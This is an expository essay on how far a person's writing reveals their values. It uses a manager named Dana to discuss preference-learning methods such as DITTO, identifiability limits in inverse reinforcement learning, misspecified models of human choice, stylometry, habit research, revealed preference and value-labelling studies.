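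This freedom doesn't affect a model's choice between two drafts of one email, but it does affect comparisons between tasks. Someone could add 100 to the reward for every possible refusal and subtract 100 from the reward for every possible performance review without changing what the trained model writes. The implicit reward therefore can't show whether Dana cares more about handling refusals or reviews well, or whether she would rather receive fewer invitations in the first place. Such priorities are a large part of what people mean by someone's values.

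The implicit reward also depends on the model that training started from. Suppose the starting model already left out the apology 80% of the time, as Dana does. Training it to match her would leave its probabilities unchanged, so both ratios would be 1 and the implicit reward would be the same for both drafts, even if Dana felt strongly about apologies. The formula measures how her writing differs from the starting model's, so it doesn't detect a value that the model's default style already reflects.

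The formula scores only texts, so it also can't distinguish respect for colleagues' time from a desire to protect her own if both would make the same sentences equally probable.

DITTO's training pairs all come from the tasks for which Dana supplied an email, so none of them includes a letter of condolence. One can still compute an implicit reward for such a letter, because the trained model assigns a probability to every text. But that reward reflects how the effects of training on refusals happen to carry over to condolences.

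### Separating what people want from how they act

Samples from many kinds of task would fill some of these gaps, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that another would remain even for an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, the use of machine learning to infer a reward function from behaviour.

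One model divides a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's reasoning, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, called the policy π. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if p(R) = π.

Any policy can fit any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given. Dana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three pairs of planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour perfectly but that nobody would accept as an account of that person.

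| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and always produces π | Zero for everything | She writes flat refusals and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she writes is exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to write anything but what she writes, and fails every time |

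Two of these pairs resemble more plausible accounts of how people write. Copying a template is a mild version of the planner that ignores its reward, since Dana would send the same words whatever she wanted that day. DITTO assumes something close to the pair in which everything she writes is what she wants, so it gives a high reward to whatever is in her samples, including the effects of haste and a cramped keyboard.

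Any sensible account of what a person wants has an opposite that fits her behaviour equally well. Suppose a planner and reward function describe Dana well. If both are reversed, she wants the opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it as she was good at getting what she wanted before, so her behaviour stays the same. It therefore can't show whether she values candour and usually acts on it, or hates candour and usually acts against her own wishes.

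Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to settle such ties, can't distinguish Dana's aims from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Applying a fitting planner to its reward function produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Given π, a programmer could write any of the pairs in the table in a few extra lines, so those pairs are all close to the minimum complexity. Reversing a sensible account also takes only a few extra characters.

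Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the absurd pairs are simpler than the sensible one, so a preference for simplicity would favour them. A sensible account has to state how strong each of a person's biases is and where it applies, and people disagree about what counts as a bias, between cultures and even from one day to the next. Long efforts to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour have also failed. These are reasons to expect a sensible account to be complicated, but they don't prove that it is. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible account had the shortest description.

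Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what this means in practice. If the true reward function could be anything, then whatever an assistant does, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

One objection is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, if Dana rereads a refusal she has written, calls it too curt and softens it, nearly everybody would take the softer version to be closer to what she wants. Her behaviour alone doesn't establish this, since she would do the same if she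 preferred the curt version but acted against her own preferences.

The theorem therefore counts more against the claim that Dana's emails reveal her values on their own than against a sensible reader's interpretation of them. Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem in principle, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. In practice, most people would grant that she usually knows what she wants and says so, which is a far weaker assumption than that every email she sends is the best she could have written.

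### When the learner is wrong about how people choose

A learner could assume a planner, meaning a model of how people act on what they want, and then solve for the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) compared several standard planners and worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

The optimality model assumes that a person always does what is best by their own reward function. If the person deviates from this in any way, the learner is no longer guaranteed to find a reward function whose best behaviour is correct. DITTO's stated assumption about the writer is a version of this model.

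Boltzmann rationality is a less strict assumption. It says that people may choose any option but choose better ones more often, with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's value), where β measures how consistent they are. A learner that assumes this will still identify the best behaviour as long as the person chooses it more often than any other. The learner doesn't need information about how much more often. If Dana usually sends the refusal she thinks best, the learner will identify it even if she occasionally sends a hurried one. But if she usually types on her phone and regards the results as second-best, her most frequent email isn't her best, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to identify the best one. Recovering her full ranking of possible behaviours is harder, because the learner's assumptions about how she chooses can be wrong only about the value of β.

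Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the mistakes can be. Their distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They found that under a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can put the inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as possible. Weak preferences illustrate why. If Dana only slightly prefers refusals that contain an apology, she will include one about half the time, and a slight miscount will make her preference look like a slight dislike. This mistake may matter little to her, but the measure gives it full weight.

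A learner that infers a person's aims from a sequence of actions relies on assumptions about how much the person discounts later consequences and how each action changes the situation. Skalse and Abate show that an error in either assumption, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. These are worst cases, and a learner that could rule out some reward functions in advance might avoid them.

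DITTO avoids both sources of error because it scores one text at a time and ignores what happens next. Both return when a learner tries to infer what Dana wants her emails to achieve. That inference depends on assumptions about how colleagues react to a flat refusal, and about how much a colleague's grudge next month matters to her compared with a free afternoon now. Inferring what she wants from an email is therefore more fragile than inferring how she wants it written.

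A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if Dana's phone made a long email impractical, a learner that assumes she considered and rejected a warm three-paragraph refusal will conclude that she dislikes warmth. DITTO makes this kind of assumption when it treats its model's drafts as if she had rejected them, although she never saw them.

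Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm done when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and the learner inferred how much the person minded lava and long walks. The researchers varied which routes the person could choose from and which ones the learner believed were available, then calculated how much reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the true options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, so these errors often did no harm. The average loss was 0.23 when the learner's list contained all of the person's routes plus a better one the person didn't have, and 2.06 when the list had that better route but was missing some of the person's own.

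That average comes from a few disastrous cases in which the learner inferred the opposite of the truth. In one, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's model of the options left out the worse route and included shorter, safer ones, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long walks. Dana could be in the same position if her phone offered only two canned replies, one cold and one colder, and she sent the less cold one. A learner that compared her reply only with warmer emails would infer that she prefers to be cold.

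Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should assume too many options rather than too few, so that its list is more likely to include the worse ones the person avoided. DITTO's list contains only the drafts its model writes. If those drafts are all warmer than Dana's reply, the comparison leaves out the colder email she decided against.

### When imitation is enough

DITTO can still produce Dana's fifth refusal without determining which of the four explanations of her emails is right, because they all predict the same refusal. Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that for their purposes any member of the right family of equivalent reward functions will do. Skalse and Abate distinguish this kind of imitation from using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what a person wants. For imitation, the inferred reward function need not match the person's intentions as long as it helps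 to reproduce the behaviour, but a mismatch defeats the purpose when the aim is to learn what the person wants.

Economists have long faced the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences in economics and machine learning, and note that in both fields many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They also explain when inferring preferences is still worthwhile. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest, and it has changed so little that past sales can't be used directly to predict the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used the estimates to compute what owners would do under different taxes.

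Imitation works for Dana as long as her circumstances resemble those in the samples. After a promotion, a move to a new office or trouble involving a colleague, an assistant would have to use a record from one set of conditions to answer a question about another, as the Danish economists did. It would need to add assumptions about how Dana chooses, just as they had to add assumptions about how buyers choose.

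Inferring preferences can be useful even though more than one set of preferences fits the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that a Google Maps project inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But the project had a vast amount of data, and the data recorded the same kind of decision that the recommendations were for. A learner predicting from four refusals how Dana would review a report has neither advantage.

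### How models choose between explanations

Because the samples fit many intentions, the learner's choice among them must depend on something in the learner itself. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that in all learning, the data will fit many solutions, so a learner needs inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some solutions over others. It adds that training on large amounts of text can give a network quite different biases from those of an untrained one. A language model's prior about Dana, meaning what it assumes before it sees any of her emails, comes from that training.

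Skalse and Abate describe how a prior can help. If the true reward function very probably belongs to a limited set, and the learner searches only that set, its model of how people choose has to be reliable only for that set. A learner that ruled out the possibilities that Dana is a self-defeating manager or hates candour would have a short list left. That list would still include both respect for other people's time and protection of her own, and the learner would have to choose between them based on which is more common among people who write as she does.

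Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which explanation a language model picks when its examples fit two. They ran the experiments in January 2023 on GPT-3 models, which are now of historical interest. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They then asked GPT-3 to label 1,200 texts in which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

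When labelling reviews, the models generally went by sentiment rather than topic, length or final punctuation. When judging whether one sentence followed from another, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while a version tuned to follow instructions relied on meaning. The two models generalised differently from the same examples because they started with different biases.

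Those biases were hard to change. Averaged over all tasks, the instruction-tuned model followed the less conventional feature 30.5% of the time. Si and colleagues then replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only that feature, so that no other feature fitted them all. This raised the figure to 51.6%, about the rate expected from a model with no preference. Adding a short explanation to each example worked better and raised it to 64.3%. The model's use of stylistic features was among the hardest to change. On the sentence-pair task, labels that named the genre of the text raised the model's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, but labels that named length made it use length slightly less.

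Labelling reviews is very different from inferring a manager's motives, and current models probably make better use of examples that settle a question. But unlike tests of personal style, the experiment includes test cases that separate the two explanations, so researchers can tell which one the model inferred. The equivalent for Dana would be to train a model on her refusals and then give it the request for ten minutes.

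Training a model's weights, as DITTO does, introduces its own bias. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a separate scoring component attached to the model's internal representation of a text. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained small models of both kinds to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

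A score of 2% is much worse than guessing. The implicit reward depended so heavily on exact wording that it was usually lower for a paraphrase of the preferred reply than for a paraphrase of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues explain that when training raises the probability of one wording, it can lower that of another with the same meaning, because both are candidates for the same place in the sentence. If the same thing happened with Dana's emails, training could raise the reward for "I can't join on Thursday" and lower it for "Thursday won't work for me", which she might like just as well.

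Eight short replies are an extreme training set, and DITTO's comparisons are more varied. But when Razin and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on ordinary chat data, implicit rewards still performed worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated replies. They performed as well or better when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics and code, so their weakness is specific to wording. Sensitivity to exact words helps a model copy a style, but when the model is learning what Dana wants, it favours the most superficial explanation.

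Robotics researchers face the same difficulty with physical demonstrations, which show a robot how to do a task but not which features of the task matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) proposes combining demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. A language model uses the instruction to identify the relevant features, and training then teaches the reward model to ignore the rest. When the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it. Dana could give such an instruction by saying, "I keep these short because people are busy." If she is right about her own reasons, this would distinguish between explanations that would fit another hundred of her refusals equally well.

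## The view that writing records habit and circumstance rather than wishes

A third view holds that a text mostly records its writer's habits and what the circumstances allowed, so it is poor evidence of what the writer wants. Dana, for example, explains her brief replies declining meetings by saying, "I keep these short because people are busy." That explanation is useful to a learner only if it is true. She may have used the same few words for so long that she now writes them out of habit, and she may have thought of the reason only when somebody asked.

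This objection goes further than underdetermination, which means that a learner might be unable to tell which aim each of Dana's words served, even if every word served one. On the habit view, many of her words serve no current aim, so the learner has no aim to infer from them.

### Words that identify a writer

Authorship analysis, which uses a text's language to work out who wrote it, gives this view some support. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, eighteenth-century political essays, some of disputed authorship. They counted function words, small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", because each writer used them at fairly steady rates that seemed to depend little on the topic. Such counts are still among the most successful ways to identify an author, according to *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*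 (Nini, 2023).

A standard measure called Burrows's Delta shows how the counts work. For each common word, the analyst takes its share of a text, subtracts the average share across all the texts and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much texts vary. The result, z, measures how unusual the writer's use of that word is. The distance between texts A and B is the average difference over N words:

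Δ(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

In Nini's example, "the" makes up 7% of text A and 3% of text B. The average is 2% and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, so the z-scores are 5 and 1. For "of" they are 1 and 4. The differences are 4 and 3, so Delta, their average, is 3.5. Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of words. Stefan Evert and colleagues found that several versions of the measure worked almost as well as the best one when they kept only whether a writer used each word more than average, less than average or about as often. A pattern of over- and underuse across many words therefore identifies a writer, and hardly anyone could monitor that pattern while writing.

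Nini proposes that people store language in ready-made units, from fragments of words to whole phrases, and produce them automatically, much as they drive a car. One study he cites estimated that about 55% of the choices in a text are prefabricated. Each person's units depend on what they have heard and repeated, so no two people have the same stock. Somebody who writes "try and", for example, will have different function-word counts from somebody who writes "try to". Nini points out that people who write "the" more often than others don't do so because they like the word.

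Nini tested this idea on news articles by 50 journalists, using 50 articles by each as known samples and another 50 as texts to attribute. By matching three-word sequences, he identified the right journalist 73% of the time, which is similar to most machine-learning results on the same articles. Some of the sequences reflected the journalists' subjects. But when he replaced the words with their grammatical categories and matched sequences of five, he still got 48% right, compared with 2% by guessing. A particular order of nouns, verbs and prepositions seems unlikely to reflect a writer's wishes.

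Nini also describes David Wright's research on the Enron emails, which are closer to Dana's. Only one of the employees Wright studied used the phrase "please review and let's discuss". Others often made the same request in different words, so the phrase is almost no evidence of what its writer cared about, even though it is excellent evidence of who wrote the email.

Writers may still be able to control their function words. There is evidence that readers process these words unconsciously, but Nini notes that it is unclear whether writers do. The argument also overgeneralizes from the features that best identify a writer to writing as a whole. Nini had about 28,000 words by each journalist to compare against, whereas Dana's four emails contain perhaps forty words, far too few to estimate how often she uses "of". From so little text, a learner can pick up only conspicuous features, such as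 a missing apology, and people are more likely to notice and control those features.

Sawant found a mismatch between an AI judge's scores and authorship scores, which may be because models copy the noticeable part of a style and miss much of the automatic part. That would weaken the argument from function words, though a conspicuous phrase can also be a habit.

### Actions that outlast their purpose

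Psychologists have studied habit mostly outside writing. According to Wood and Neal's *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (2007), a person repeats an action in one setting, usually for a reason, and memory slowly links the setting to the action. Eventually the setting triggers the action directly, and the reason no longer matters. A fully formed habit thus resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's hypothetical planner that ignores its reward function.

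In the classic experiments, rats that had recently learned to press a lever for food soon stopped when experimenters paired the food with a toxin, but rats with far more practice kept pressing, at least for a while. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (Wood, Labrecque and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar result in humans, from a study by David Neal and colleagues of people eating popcorn at the cinema. Those with a popcorn habit said they disliked stale popcorn but ate as much of it as they did of fresh popcorn, so the amount they ate did not reveal their tastes.

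*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes an experiment on speech, which is closer to writing style. A standard procedure for changing how loudly people speak, by activating a goal outside their awareness, had no effect on people who habitually spoke loudly in that setting. Habits also depend on their settings. When students moved to a new university, habits such as reading the newspaper broke down if the move changed the setting, and changes in the students' goals couldn't explain this.

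Applying these findings to email is an extrapolation, but the same kind of test would work. Dana's colleagues could tell her that they have plenty of time and would like to know more about why she can't come. If she wrote short refusals out of respect for their time, her emails should get longer. If she kept writing ten words, the brevity would look like a habit she had kept after the reason for it was gone.

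It isn't clear how much of everyday life is habitual in this sense. In the diary studies that Wood and Neal cite, participants recorded once an hour what they were doing, and they repeated about 45% of the behaviours in the same place almost every day. But people may repeat something daily because they have a good reason to each day. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked about habit directly. Six times a day for a week, 105 people in the UK and Australia reported what they were doing. They said that habit had prompted 65% of the behaviours, that they carried out 88% habitually, and that 76% were in line with their intentions.

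Habit can shape how someone writes a message without prompting the decision behind it. Dana may decide afresh each time whether to attend a meeting, but use her habitual wording when she declines. Her email would then be good evidence that she wanted to keep Thursday afternoon free, but its style would be poor evidence of her wishes.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

Dana may not be able to tell a learner which of her phrases are habits. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022), Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood tested how well people explain their own habitual behaviour. In one study, 112 American college students estimated that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee, the researchers wrote in an article for CNN (2022). But when the researchers tracked the students' coffee drinking and tiredness for a week, habit was just as strong an influence.

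The other study, of 809 adults, was about responding to a stranger's request for help. Habit again predicted behaviour at least as well as people's inner states did, but participants blamed their mood for their reluctance to help. Turning down a stranger is fairly similar to turning down a meeting, so "people are busy" could be a sincere but mistaken explanation of why Dana writes as she does.

Readers may make the same mistake about other people. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that observers tend to credit an action to the person's will when habit is responsible, but it leaves testing this to future research. A language model learns how people explain behaviour from the explanations they write, so it could well share this tendency. PROSE's prompt encourages the tendency by stating that preferences account for how the user writes.

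People take some account of habit. *Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) found that diary keepers regarded their habits as less informative about themselves than their other behaviour. If the diary keepers are right, a learner should give less weight to whatever recurs unchanged in Dana's emails. PROSE does the opposite when it keeps the preferences that her samples confirm most consistently.

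### Habits as the remains of earlier choices

A defender of learning from samples can accept all of this and point out that Wood and Neal themselves describe habits as typically the residue of past goals. Someone who fastens a seat belt without thinking probably wanted to be safe when they started doing it. Across 33 studies, habit strength correlated with how strongly people's goals favoured the behaviour (r = 0.43). When people recorded the actions they wanted to change, only about a quarter were strongly habitual. If Dana once decided that padding a refusal with apologies was insincere, her emails may still reflect that decision, even though she no longer thinks about it.

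A correlation of 0.43 is moderate, meaning that the two measures share about 18% of their variation. Wood and Neal add that some of the correlation could run in the other direction, because people infer their goals from their habits. A student who always does homework after dinner may conclude that academic success must matter to them. Habits also change slowly, so a phrase may reflect what Dana wanted at a job she left years ago. If she copied the phrase from an earlier boss, it may reflect the boss's choices instead.

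The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska defend a stronger claim, that goals drive all human action. One of their examples is a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. On their view, a leftover goal of using that entrance overrode his goal of using another. Wood, Mazar and Neal object that no experiment could refute such a theory, because whenever researchers rule out one goal, the theory's defenders can suggest another. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies the same problem for Dana's brevity, which a learner could connect to any goal.

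### Limits of time, knowledge and skill

People also fall short of their wishes when they choose deliberately. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times.

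Most of these conditions arise in email. Tapping a reply that the phone suggests is a passive choice, and so is leaving a sentence in a machine's draft, as many of DITTO's participants did. Few people have much experience writing condolence letters. Softening a refusal takes effort now and earns goodwill later.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for such lapses, including false beliefs and plans that a person makes and then abandons. It represents the abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. Yet the same person prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23).

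In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café and must pass a doughnut shop. Each place gives her one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose, for illustration, that a doughnut is worth 10 and then −8, while the café is worth 2 and then 5. The shop is three steps away, the café is five, and k is 1.

| | Full value | Value when Alice sets off | Value at the shop door |
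|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | 10/1 − 8/2 = 6.00 |
| Vegetarian café | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2/6 + 5/7 = 1.05 | 2/3 + 5/4 = 1.92 |

Alice heads for the café because it looks slightly better than the doughnut shop from where she starts. At the shop door, the doughnut looks three times as good, and she goes in. A learner that assumed her choice showed her preferences would conclude that she prefers doughnuts, although the café is worth more to her overall. A second character, Beth, has similar preferences but knows she would give in at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

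Evans and colleagues then gave their learner three trips by one person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. The learner estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for inconsistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people reason as the learner does, but it suggests that many don't simply count choices.

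By the same logic, one refusal that Dana spent fifteen minutes softening could be better evidence of what she wants than three she wrote quickly. But a finished email doesn't show how long it took to write.

False beliefs can also make a person's writing a poor guide to her wishes. Dana may want to be kind but leave out apologies because she wrongly believes her colleagues find them tiresome. In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's without telling them what the walker knew. The participants gave explanations based on false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop was closed, more often than explanations based on temptation. People readily consider what someone else might not know, and a learner reading Dana's emails would have to do the same.

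Skill also limits the options people choose from. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that someone crossing a city usually picks from a few familiar methods, such as walking or taking a taxi. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be quicker but may never occur to them, so it would be a mistake to infer from their choice that they enjoy sitting in taxis. Phrases work the same way if Nini is right about stored units. Dana may have no ready-made way of declining warmly, especially if she is writing in a second language. Nini found that the phrases missing from a writer's work helped to identify the writer. Their absence doesn't show that the writer considered and rejected them, although DITTO ranks them as if the writer had.

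Evans and colleagues, like Cundy and Filan, conclude that all these limits are reasons to build a better learner. Cundy and Filan tried their method on Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to reach another. Their learner predicted the players' targets much more accurately when it modelled people as planning in familiar chunks. So imperfect behaviour can still reveal what people want. But in these studies the learner had a record of every step and a map of the alternatives. Four finished emails don't show whether Dana was in a hurry, what she believed about her colleagues or which other phrases came to mind.

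### Whether Dana stands by her style

Dana might have had all the time and skill she needed and still wish she wrote more warmly. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of such conflicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). In his account, people have desires about what to do and second-order desires about which desires to have and act on. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants it to stop moving him to act. The other is content with his and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Both take the drug, so an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

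Two managers could send identical refusals, one content with her bluntness and the other uncomfortable with it. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about a daily smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. What people do can also differ from what they endorse in less troubled behaviour, such as driving, where people have preferred a self-driving car that is more cautious than they are.

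The economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference on different grounds in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economists often assumed that people prefer whatever they choose, and that what they prefer serves their own welfare. Sen replied that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even though another option would suit them better. In a later example of his, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. An observer might wrongly conclude that she doesn't like apples.

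If Dana's team has agreed to keep emails short, she may write curtly because she values keeping agreements, even if she dislikes writing that way. Her style would then reflect a value, but someone who read only her emails would probably guess the wrong one.

Habit research suggests that such cases are a minority. In the data from Rebar and colleagues, habit prompted 65% of behaviours and 76% were in line with intentions, so at least 41% were both habitual and intended. But people can intend to do things they don't endorse, as the unhappy addict does when taking the drug. If Riggle is right that style in the full sense expresses a person's ideals, then people do endorse their style, but much of what a model imitates won't count as style in that sense.

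Dana's wish to be warmer also needs scrutiny, because past behaviour can be a better guide to what people will do than their stated wishes. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe research in which people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it whatever intentions they stated. If Dana says she wants to write warmly but still sends ten-word messages even when she has a free afternoon and a full keyboard, her wish may have little to do with how she wants to live.

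A learner should weigh the evidence according to its purpose. If it is meant to predict Dana's emails next month, it should trust her past emails over her resolution to write more warmly. But a drafting assistant is meant to write emails she will be glad to have sent, so it should take the resolution seriously even if she has never acted on it. The effort of writing warmly may have kept her from doing so, and the assistant removes that effort. Training it to match her old emails would reproduce their lack of warmth even though she no longer faced that obstacle.

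### Audience and role

Writers also adapt to their readers. In *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984), the sociolinguist Allan Bell argued that people shift their style mainly in response to their listeners. He recorded the same newsreaders on two New Zealand radio stations, a national one with a higher-status audience and a local community one. On the community station, they pronounced the "t" in words like "writer" as something close to a "d" more often, by about 20 percentage points on average. The newsreaders, the studios and the kind of text were the same, so the audience was the most plausible cause.

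A person's role can affect their writing just as strongly. Nini mentions Derek Bentley, whom a British court convicted of murder in 1952 partly because of a statement taken down by the police. The phrase "I then", which is typical of police language, appears repeatedly in the statement, and linguists later treated this as evidence of police interference. Anyone inferring Bentley's character from the statement would have been relying partly on the language of the police. Dana's refusals could similarly reflect how managers in her company are expected to write, or what she thinks the recipients expect.

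This argument is stronger against reading one kind of email than against reading a person's writing in general, because how people adapt their writing to their audience is also informative. If Dana is blunt with everyone, the bluntness may well come from her rather than her circumstances. If she is blunt with junior staff and warm with directors, the contrast suggests something about her that neither set of emails would show alone. People also have some choice in how they play a role. Nini summarises a theory by Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod in which people perform an identity through the choices they make in a situation, within the limits of the language available to them. A learner would need emails to several audiences to see those choices.

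### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Each argument so far depends on Dana having a preference that her writing hides or distorts. But some psychologists argue that people often have no ranking of the options until someone asks for one, and that the ranking they then construct depends on how they are asked.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1973, in which they offered a pair of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Bet A gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. Bet B gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers chose between the bets, they picked A and B about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they set a higher price on B about 88% of the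 time. Among those who had chosen A, 87% set a higher price on B.

If a single stable ranking had produced both answers, they should have agreed. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the amount. Similarly, Dana might pick the blunt draft when she sees two side by side, but give the warm one a higher mark when she rates each separately. The question of which she really prefers might have no answer. DITTO's reward function gives every text one fixed score for each task, which presupposes that there is an answer.

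People may still have some stable preferences even though preference reversals occur. The gamblers were comparing unfamiliar bets of equal average value, where small influences can easily change people's choices. The economist Charles Plott has argued that people discover what they prefer through practice and feedback, so their choices become more consistent with experience. Dana has probably turned down hundreds of meetings and seen how her colleagues reacted, so she may have a firm preference about how to do it. But she may have no settled view on how to weigh speed against tact in a junior colleague's report until she has one in front of her.

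A learner could find out where Dana's preferences are settled by asking her to make the same comparison in different forms on different days. If her answers agreed, the learner could treat them as a preference and check whether her emails reflect it. If they kept changing, more samples of her writing would increase the learner's confidence but not its accuracy.

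## How much of a person's values can be read from their writing

Part of the disagreement about Dana's emails is over how well a person's writing predicts their values. Researchers can measure this by collecting writing from many people, finding out in some other way what those people value, and comparing the two. The result would help estimate the ratio that the odds calculation had to assume.

Researchers who study values in text have asked several different questions, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

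| Question | Dana's case |
|---|---|
| What value does a sentence express? | "We have to keep the client's data safe" expresses security, whoever wrote it |
| What can a reader infer about a person's values from what she writes about? | Dana mentions safety more often than her colleagues do |
| What can a reader infer from her style if the subject is the same? | Dana and her colleagues decline the same meeting for the same reason, and her email is the flattest |

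Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten values: security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, people who care a lot about power tend to care less about universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. In questionnaires based on the theory, people report how important each value is to them.

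### Recognising a value in a text

Readers often disagree about which value a text expresses. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had two people label each of 1,000 short Russian texts with one of Schwartz's ten values. The two chose the same value for 62% of the texts. The study also tested twenty language models against reference labels that two other models had agreed on. The twenty models matched these labels 68% of the time on average, a figure that partly measures agreement among models. The best model matched them 86% of the time. When the models erred, they often chose a related value. For example, they labelled 30% of the texts about universalism as benevolence, which is concern for people close to the writer.

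Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate the values in 30 social media posts each. Agreement was low overall. For example, everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it strongly expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. A standard GPT model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other. When Epstein and colleagues adapted a model to each rater using a few of that person's own ratings, its predictions matched the rater's judgments considerably better than other people's ratings did. So the value a post seems to express depends partly on the reader, just as one colleague could see respect for other people's time in Dana's refusal and another could see self-importance.

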